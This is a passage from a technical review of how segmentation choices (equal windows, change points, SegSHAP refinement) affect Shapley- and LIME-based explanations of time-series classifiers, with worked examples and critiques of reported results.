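| 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | samples 61–80 |

All these scores are correct. The shorter windows compare the spike with pieces of the plateau, and the 20-sample windows compare it with the whole plateau.

A deletion test that replaces ten samples would give the best score to the shortest windows. If it follows the 5-sample ranking, it replaces the spike and five samples of the plateau, and the output falls by 0.55. The output falls by 0.4 with the 10-sample ranking and by 0.3 with the 20-sample ranking. For a linear model, splitting every window in half can't worsen the average result of this test if the explainer and the test use the same filler and the test breaks ties at random. If longer windows do better on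 real data, one possible reason is interaction between samples.

### Eight segmentation methods compared

Papadeas and colleagues compared equal-length windows with seven methods that look at the signal. One was NNSegment, from LIMESegment. The others were:

- ClaSP, which trains a classifier to distinguish the stretches on either side of a possible cut.
- Information gain segmentation, which chooses the cuts that reduce entropy most.
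- Greedy Gaussian segmentation, which models each segment as data from a Gaussian distribution.
- Binary segmentation, which cuts at the strongest change point and then repeats the search on both sides.
- Bottom-up segmentation, which starts with many short segments and merges neighbours.
- Kernel change point detection, which transforms the signal and looks for shifts in its mean.

They used five datasets:

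| Dataset | What it records | Channels | Samples | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | Hand position while drawing a gun or pointing | 1 | 150 | 2 |
| UWAVE | Hand acceleration during gestures | 3 | 315 | 8 |
| EOG | Electrical signals around the eye | 2 | 1,250 | 12 |
| KeplerLightCurves | Brightness of stars | 1 | 4,767 | 7 |
| MilitaryPress | Body positions during an exercise | 8 | 161 | 4 |

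The four classifiers were ResNet (a convolutional network), a random forest, QUANT (decision trees that use quantiles of many intervals) and MiniRocket (a linear classifier that uses the output of many convolutional filters). Papadeas and colleagues estimated Shapley values with either zeros or the training average as background, and scored the explanations with InterpretTime and AUC Difference.

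For most combinations of dataset and classifier, the results hardly changed with the segmentation, the background or the test's filler. Most of the results look like ties, although Papadeas and colleagues call equal-length windows the clear winner while describing the results as "superior or similar". A tie still favors equal-length windows in practice, because cutting a series into them takes almost no computation.

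They attribute the similar results to the other methods often producing very similar segmentations. This makes the comparison a weaker test of where to cut, because two methods that cut in nearly the same places will get nearly the same score, even if the exact placement of a boundary can matter a great deal.

Their measure of similarity was a normalised entropy of the segment lengths. If segment $k$ has length $\ell_k$, the usual form is

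$$H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\ell_k}{T}\log\frac{\ell_k}{T}$$

The normalised entropy of the segment lengths equals 1 when all segments have the same length. Three segments of 90, 5 and 5 samples give 0.36. But ten segments that alternate between 15 and 5 samples give 0.94, even though every second segment is three times as long as its neighbours. Segmentations with values near 1 can therefore still have clearly different boundaries.

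### Where the choice made a difference

The results varied noticeably for ResNet on KeplerLightCurves and for MiniRocket on GunPoint and MilitaryPress.

Uneven segments had no consistent advantage or disadvantage on KeplerLightCurves, where the binary, information gain and greedy Gaussian methods produced a mixture of very long and very short segments. These three methods scored lower than the others on InterpretTime when the explainer used zeros and the test used noise matched to the data. They scored higher than the others when the test used the overall mean, especially if the explainer used the training average. AUC Difference varied little between most segmentations.

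It is unclear which background is better for the same dataset. Papadeas and colleagues suggest in one passage that the average background suits a test with the overall mean, but report in another that the zero background did better in that test.

For MiniRocket on GunPoint, the average background scored best on AUC Difference with every segmentation tested, while zeros scored best on InterpretTime. To find out why, Papadeas and colleagues kept ClaSP's segments fixed and tracked the classifier's accuracy as InterpretTime replaced more of the signal. With explanations based on the average background, accuracy fell slightly and then rose again, never dropping to chance level. This violates InterpretTime's assumption that replacing important points steadily removes the evidence.

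They suspect that InterpretTime may work reliably only for deep networks, which tolerate its noisy training better than other classifiers. However, none of the classifiers in this study had that training, and the two tests also disagreed for ResNet, a deep network. Across the few cases where the backgrounds differed substantially, Papadeas and colleagues favour the training average. In preliminary experiments, a background of several random training recordings did marginally better than either, but took much more computation.

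They also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method. The similar scores across methods support the claim that the method matters little, but their paper reports no experiment that keeps the method fixed and varies only the number, so there is no direct support for the claim that the number matters more. The *GroupSegment-SHAP* experiment on electrical transformers held the number fixed and changed only the placement of the cuts, with mixed results.

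### Dividing a score by the segment's length

Deletion tests need a score for every sample, but a segment-based explainer produces one score per segment. The simplest conversion gives each sample the whole score $\phi_S$ of its segment $S$. The samples' scores then add up to $|S|\,\phi_S$, where $|S|$ is the number of samples, so a long segment counts many times over. Papadeas and colleagues instead give each sample an equal share:

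$$\phi_t = \frac{\phi_S}{|S|}, \qquad \sum_{t \in S}\phi_t = \phi_S$$

Suppose a 100-sample recording has three segments:

| Segment | Length | Segment score | Each sample's score without correction | Each sample's score with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.008 |
| B | 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| C | 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |

Without the correction, the samples' scores add up to 27, although the segments contribute only 0.8 in total. The correction brings the sum back to 0.8 and ranks B's samples above A's. If every segment had 20 samples, the correction would divide every score by 20 and leave the order unchanged.

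The correction improved the AUCSE in the large majority of cases. It helped most on EOG and KeplerLightCurves, the datasets with the most uneven segments, and barely changed the results for equal-length windows.

Some of this gain follows from how the tests work. If the effects of A and B add up and spread evenly within each segment, replacing ten samples lowers the output by 0.3 when the test starts with B, but by only 0.08 when it starts with A. For a given number of replaced samples, the output drops most when the samples with the largest effect per sample are replaced first, and the correction sorts them in that order.

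The original scores still show which segment contributed most, with A ranking first. The correction also understates short events in long segments. If A's whole effect came from a five-sample spike, each sample of the spike would contribute 0.08, more than any sample of B, but the corrected map would give each one 0.008 and rank it below B.

### Changing the number of change points

Skandali's 2026 master's thesis at the University of Ioannina includes the kind of experiment that Papadeas and colleagues left out. She ran LIMESegment with different numbers of change points on five UCR archive datasets and explained the same MiniRocket-based classifier each time. Her test reverses the top segment in time and measures how much the probability of the predicted class changes.

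| Dataset | Samples | Average change in probability, by number of change points |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 286 | 3: 0.204; 5: 0.072; 7: 0.040; 15: 0.001 |
| ECG200 | 96 | 2: 0.312; 4: 0.191; 8: 0.027; 10: 0.016 |
| GunPointMaleVersusFemale | 150 | 3: 0.025; 6: 0.017; 8: 0.010; 10: 0.001 |
| Chinatown | 24 | 2: 0.258; 5: 0.305; 7: 0.371; 15: 0.004 |
| Strawberry | 235 | 5: 0.151; 7: 0.251; 10: 0.295; 15: 0.233 |

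On Coffee, the score with 15 change points is about 200 times smaller than with three. Segments average 18 samples with 15 change points and 72 with three, and the test disturbs less of the signal when the top segment is shorter. The drop in score therefore doesn't mean that the explanation is 200 times worse.

The problem is clearest in Chinatown, where 15 change points would divide the 24 samples into 16 segments, at least eight of them only one sample long. Reversing a single sample changes nothing, so such a segment would score zero on this test even if the classifier depended on it entirely. A longer segment can also score zero if it looks the same after reversal, as it might with a symmetric peak in the middle.

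However, segment length doesn't explain the whole table. On Chinatown and Strawberry, the score rose at first as the segments got shorter. LIMESegment's ranking may have improved enough to outweigh the smaller disturbance. Sampling noise may also contribute, since the surrogate has more weights to estimate when there are more segments. Skandali reports one value per setting and no spread between runs.

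Skandali also shows recordings from GunPointMaleVersusFemale and Strawberry for which different numbers of change points gave top segments that share no samples. The reversal test can't cause this disagreement, because LIMESegment picks the top segment before the test begins. The disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong, because the two segments may be answers to different questions about the same model, as in the example of the spike and the plateau.

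### Changing the length of a sliding window

For TSHAP, Skandali used the test that Le Nguyen and Ifrim ran on real data. It gives long segments less of an advantage because it always replaces 10% of the samples with zeros, whatever the window length. Higher scores are better. These are the results for sliding windows of different lengths, as a share of the series:

| Dataset | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
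|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | −0.024 | 0.269 | 0.339 | 0.225 |
| ECG200 | 0.121 | 0.153 | 0.114 | 0.094 |
| Chinatown | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.179 | −0.018 |
| GunPointMaleVersusFemale | 0.277 | 0.231 | 0.178 | 0.026 |
| Strawberry | 0.046 | 0.298 | 0.345 | 0.423 |

Chinatown's first three values are the same because all three settings used two-sample windows. The best length was the shortest tested for GunPointMaleVersusFemale and the longest tested for Strawberry, so a length outside the tested range might have done better on either.

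A fixed segment length of 10% gives an average of 0.231 over the five datasets. Choosing the best length for each dataset raises the average to 0.274, a 19% increase, but this overstates the benefit of tuning because the same recordings are used both to choose the length and to measure the result.

Long windows worked better on Strawberry, which suggests that the classifier doesn't just add up separate effects. The dataset contains spectra of fruit purees, and replacing two neighbouring measurements may barely affect a broad peak. The experimental settings may also explain the result. In Skandali's main comparison, TSHAP scored a window at every fifth position and interpolated the rest. If she used the same stride here, two-sample windows skipped three of every five samples. The main comparison also used the training average as the explainer's background but zeros in the test.

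The version of TSHAP that joins windows into regions did best with different window lengths, 20% instead of 10% on Coffee and 1% instead of 5% on ECG200. On GunPointMaleVersusFemale, its score was negative at every length. A window length that works well for one explainer may therefore work poorly for another, even when both start from the same window scores.

### SegSHAP and its shorter segments

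Skandali proposes SegSHAP so that users don't have to choose a number of change points or a window length. It works as follows:

1. Find change points with PELT, using a penalty that depends on the length of the series.
2. Look for segments longer than 3% of the series and run PELT inside them with a lower penalty.
3. Keep a split if PELT finds a change point, and repeat for up to three rounds.
4. Score each final segment against the rest of the series with TSHAP's two-player formula, and divide the score equally among its samples.

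She tested it on 16 UCR datasets with two classes each, using the same 10% replacement test. After three rounds, SegSHAP beat both versions of TSHAP on 13 of them. Averaging her results shows how much of this success came from the refinement:

| Explainer | Average score | Datasets where it beat both versions of TSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| SegSHAP, initial change points | 0.246 | 5 |
| SegSHAP, one round | 0.288 | 8 |
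| SegSHAP, two rounds | 0.307 | 12 |
| SegSHAP, three rounds | 0.317 | 13 |
| TSHAP, sliding windows | 0.242 | – |
| TSHAP, regions | 0.167 | – |

SegSHAP's initial change points were no better on average than TSHAP's sliding windows. SegSHAP did better only after refinement raised its average number of segments from about 8 to 26. TSHAP's windows stayed at 10% of the series, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of segment boundaries from the effect of segment length.

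Skandali also varied TSHAP's window length on five datasets, and TSHAP's best setting beat SegSHAP on four of them. This comparison favours TSHAP because it uses the best of several TSHAP results, selected after the test. Even so, SegSHAP's advantage of 13 datasets to three depends partly on TSHAP's window length.

SegSHAP won on the fifth dataset, Chinatown, but that win is weak evidence for the value of change points. Every boundary that Skandali lists for individual recordings is a multiple of five, which suggests that the software considered a cut only at every fifth sample. After refinement, each 24-sample Chinatown series had five segments, none longer than five samples. If cuts could fall only at multiples of five, these segments were equal-length windows, except that the last was one sample shorter.

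The median segment also had five samples on 11 of the other 15 datasets. SegSHAP had therefore cut much of the signal as finely as the detector seems to allow. Skandali doesn't compare SegSHAP with fixed five-sample windows scored by the same formula, which would show whether the change points added anything.

Shortening the segments through three rounds of refinement raised the score on 11 datasets, left it unchanged on Chinatown and lowered it on four. Those four were ProximalPhalanxOutlineCorrect, a set of hand outlines, and the collection's only sets of food spectra, Coffee, Wine and Strawberry. The drop on all three food datasets fits the idea that their classifiers respond to broad features.

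SegSHAP also doesn't entirely remove the need to choose a length, because its 3% threshold has to be chosen instead. Raising this threshold to 15% lowered the score on BeetleFly from 0.685 to 0.304 but raised it on Strawberry from 0.204 to 0.323.

Skandali found that varying the minimum segment length from 0.01 to 0.10 made essentially no difference to the scores. If these values are fractions of the series length, a minimum of 0.10 would rule out most of the refined segments, so the scores should have changed. The refinement step may have ignored the limit.

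The choice of detector can also affect the score. Replacing PELT's squared-error cost with a Gaussian one changed the score from 0.392 to −0.424 on ProximalPhalanxOutlineCorrect, but by less than 0.06 on most other datasets. The Gaussian cost may also have changed the number of segments, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of their placement either.

### Stability and shared boundaries

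Segment boundaries that are chosen from the signal can move when the signal changes slightly. Skandali added a small amount of noise to each recording, explained it again and compared the top 10% of samples before and after. She counted an explanation as stable if the overlap between the two sets was at least 70% of their union. On average over the 16 datasets, 60% of SegSHAP's explanations were stable, compared with 74% for TSHAP's sliding windows and 49% for its regions. Sliding windows were more stable than SegSHAP on every dataset except GunPoint. Skandali points out that noise can alter both SegSHAP's scores and its boundaries, whereas sliding windows stay in place.

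Using the same boundaries for every recording in a dataset makes the segments easier to compare. Skandali did this by treating the recordings as channels of a single multichannel series and looking for change points common to many channels. She then scored the shared segments separately in each recording. In the 10% test, shared boundaries did better than individual ones on seven datasets, equally well on Chinatown and worse on eight. Individual boundaries therefore had no consistent advantage, although the two approaches may have used different numbers of segments.

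Her other way of sharing boundaries can create extra segments by accident. A time becomes a boundary if at least half of the recordings have a change point there. To allow for small differences in timing, an optional setting also counts each change point at the samples on either side. On Coffee, this setting increased the number of segments from 27 to 79 because each of the 26 shared boundaries became three consecutive ones. The extra segments were each one sample long and did not mark new events.

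### Two cuts and five fillers for an engine model

*On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* applied LIME and SHAP to both equal-length windows and change-point segments. The network being explained predicts how long an aircraft engine will keep working from 20 series of 160 time steps each. The paper combined both segmentation methods with five ways to replace a segment's values: zeros, ones, the segment's mean, uniform noise and normal noise. It scored the explanations of 256 recordings on eight measures.

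This design could have shown whether the best cut depends on the filler. But the published results give one value for each explainer and filler, without separating the cuts, so they provide no evidence about which cut is better.

Selectivity measures how much the prediction worsens when the highest-scored points are removed. For LIME, it varied considerably with the filler, from 0.560 to 0.835. Zeros did best for both LIME and SHAP, but they may have had an advantage, because the study's example of removing points in this test is also to replace them with zeros.

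The researchers' tests of Grad-CAM give indirect evidence about length. Grad-CAM scores larger regions of the input when it uses deeper layers of the network. Selectivity and stability fell with depth, and the researchers suggest that large regions are more likely to include unimportant points. However, three other measures improved with depth, and the layers differ in more than region size.

### Scores and readability

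People who favour data-driven boundaries can reply that these scores don't measure whether a person can understand the segments. A cardiologist can interpret a high attribution for a complete wave more easily than one for samples 121–144. A deletion test can't measure this difference because it converts every explanation into a list of samples and discards the boundaries.

Skandali, who also objects to arbitrary windows, recommends that future studies check whether explanations are understandable and useful to people in realistic settings.

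The reply is fair, but it is a stronger argument for long, recognisable segments than for the segments that did best in her tests. On BeetleFly, refinement increased the average number of segments from 14 to 57 while the score more than doubled. A reader may find 57 short segments harder to interpret than 14 longer ones, even if all their boundaries follow the signal. Readability also needs separate evidence, because a boundary at a statistical change may not match anything a specialist would recognise.

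### Splitting only the important segments

One compromise is to give the reader a coarse overview with a few long segments, then add detail by splitting only those that seem important. Dynamic WindowSHAP and the search by Meng and colleagues both do this.

Skandali's hierarchical version of SegSHAP looks for change points inside the segments with the largest scores. It then estimates a Shapley value for each resulting piece while keeping the rest of the recording unchanged, and multiplies the pieces' scores by a common factor so they add up to the original segment's score.

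This raised the average over the 16 datasets only from 0.317 to 0.318, with gains on 11 and losses on four. The largest gain was 0.045 on Coffee, and the largest loss was 0.062 on Wine. A large effect was unlikely because the initial refinement had already made most segments short. The top segment split in only three of 316 GunPointMaleVersusFemale recordings, but in all 180 ShapeletSim recordings.

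The rescaling step can also go badly wrong when evidence is redundant. The original segment $w$ has TSHAP's score $\phi(w)$, the average of its effect when removed from the full signal and its effect when added to filler alone. Before rescaling, the scores of its pieces add up to only the first of these effects, $f(x)-f(x_{-w})$, because everything outside $w$ stays in place. The multiplying factor is therefore

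$$\frac{\phi(w)}{f(x)-f(x_{-w})}$$

If another segment contains the same evidence, removing $w$ changes almost nothing, so the denominator is close to zero. Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the full recording, 0.91 without $w$, 0.90 with $w$ alone and 0 for the filler. The original segment scores 0.445. If its two pieces score 0.04 and −0.05, the factor is −44.5 and their final scores are −1.78 and 2.225. The piece that supported the class now appears to oppose it strongly. The published algorithm has no safeguard against this. A safer version would show the pieces' unscaled scores separately, with a note that they were computed with the rest of the recording present.

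Like Dynamic WindowSHAP, the hierarchical version can leave a long segment whole because opposing effects within it cancel. SegSHAP's initial refinement avoids this problem because it checks every long segment, whatever its score. It still leaves a segment whole if the detector finds no change inside, which happened for about two thirds of the long segments on ECG200.

### Reporting several lengths

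A user can also run the explainer with several window lengths and show all the results. In the example at the start of this section, lengths of 5, 10 and 20 samples would reveal both the spike and the plateau, whereas any single length would rank one of them second. If the same moment ranks first at every length, the finding doesn't depend on the choice of length. If the top moment changes, either the model uses evidence of different durations or its response depends on what else is missing from the input.

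This need not take much computation. For a 200-sample series, TSHAP with windows of 10, 20 and 40 samples and a stride of 5 has 109 window positions, and scoring them all takes 220 queries.

Skandali's results support checking more than one window length, since no single length was best for all five datasets. They are less useful for deciding how to combine the maps. Averaging the maps would hide where they disagree, and keeping only the one with the best deletion score would tune the explanation to the deletion test. Showing them side by side avoids both problems, but she didn't test whether readers understand the model better with three maps than with one.
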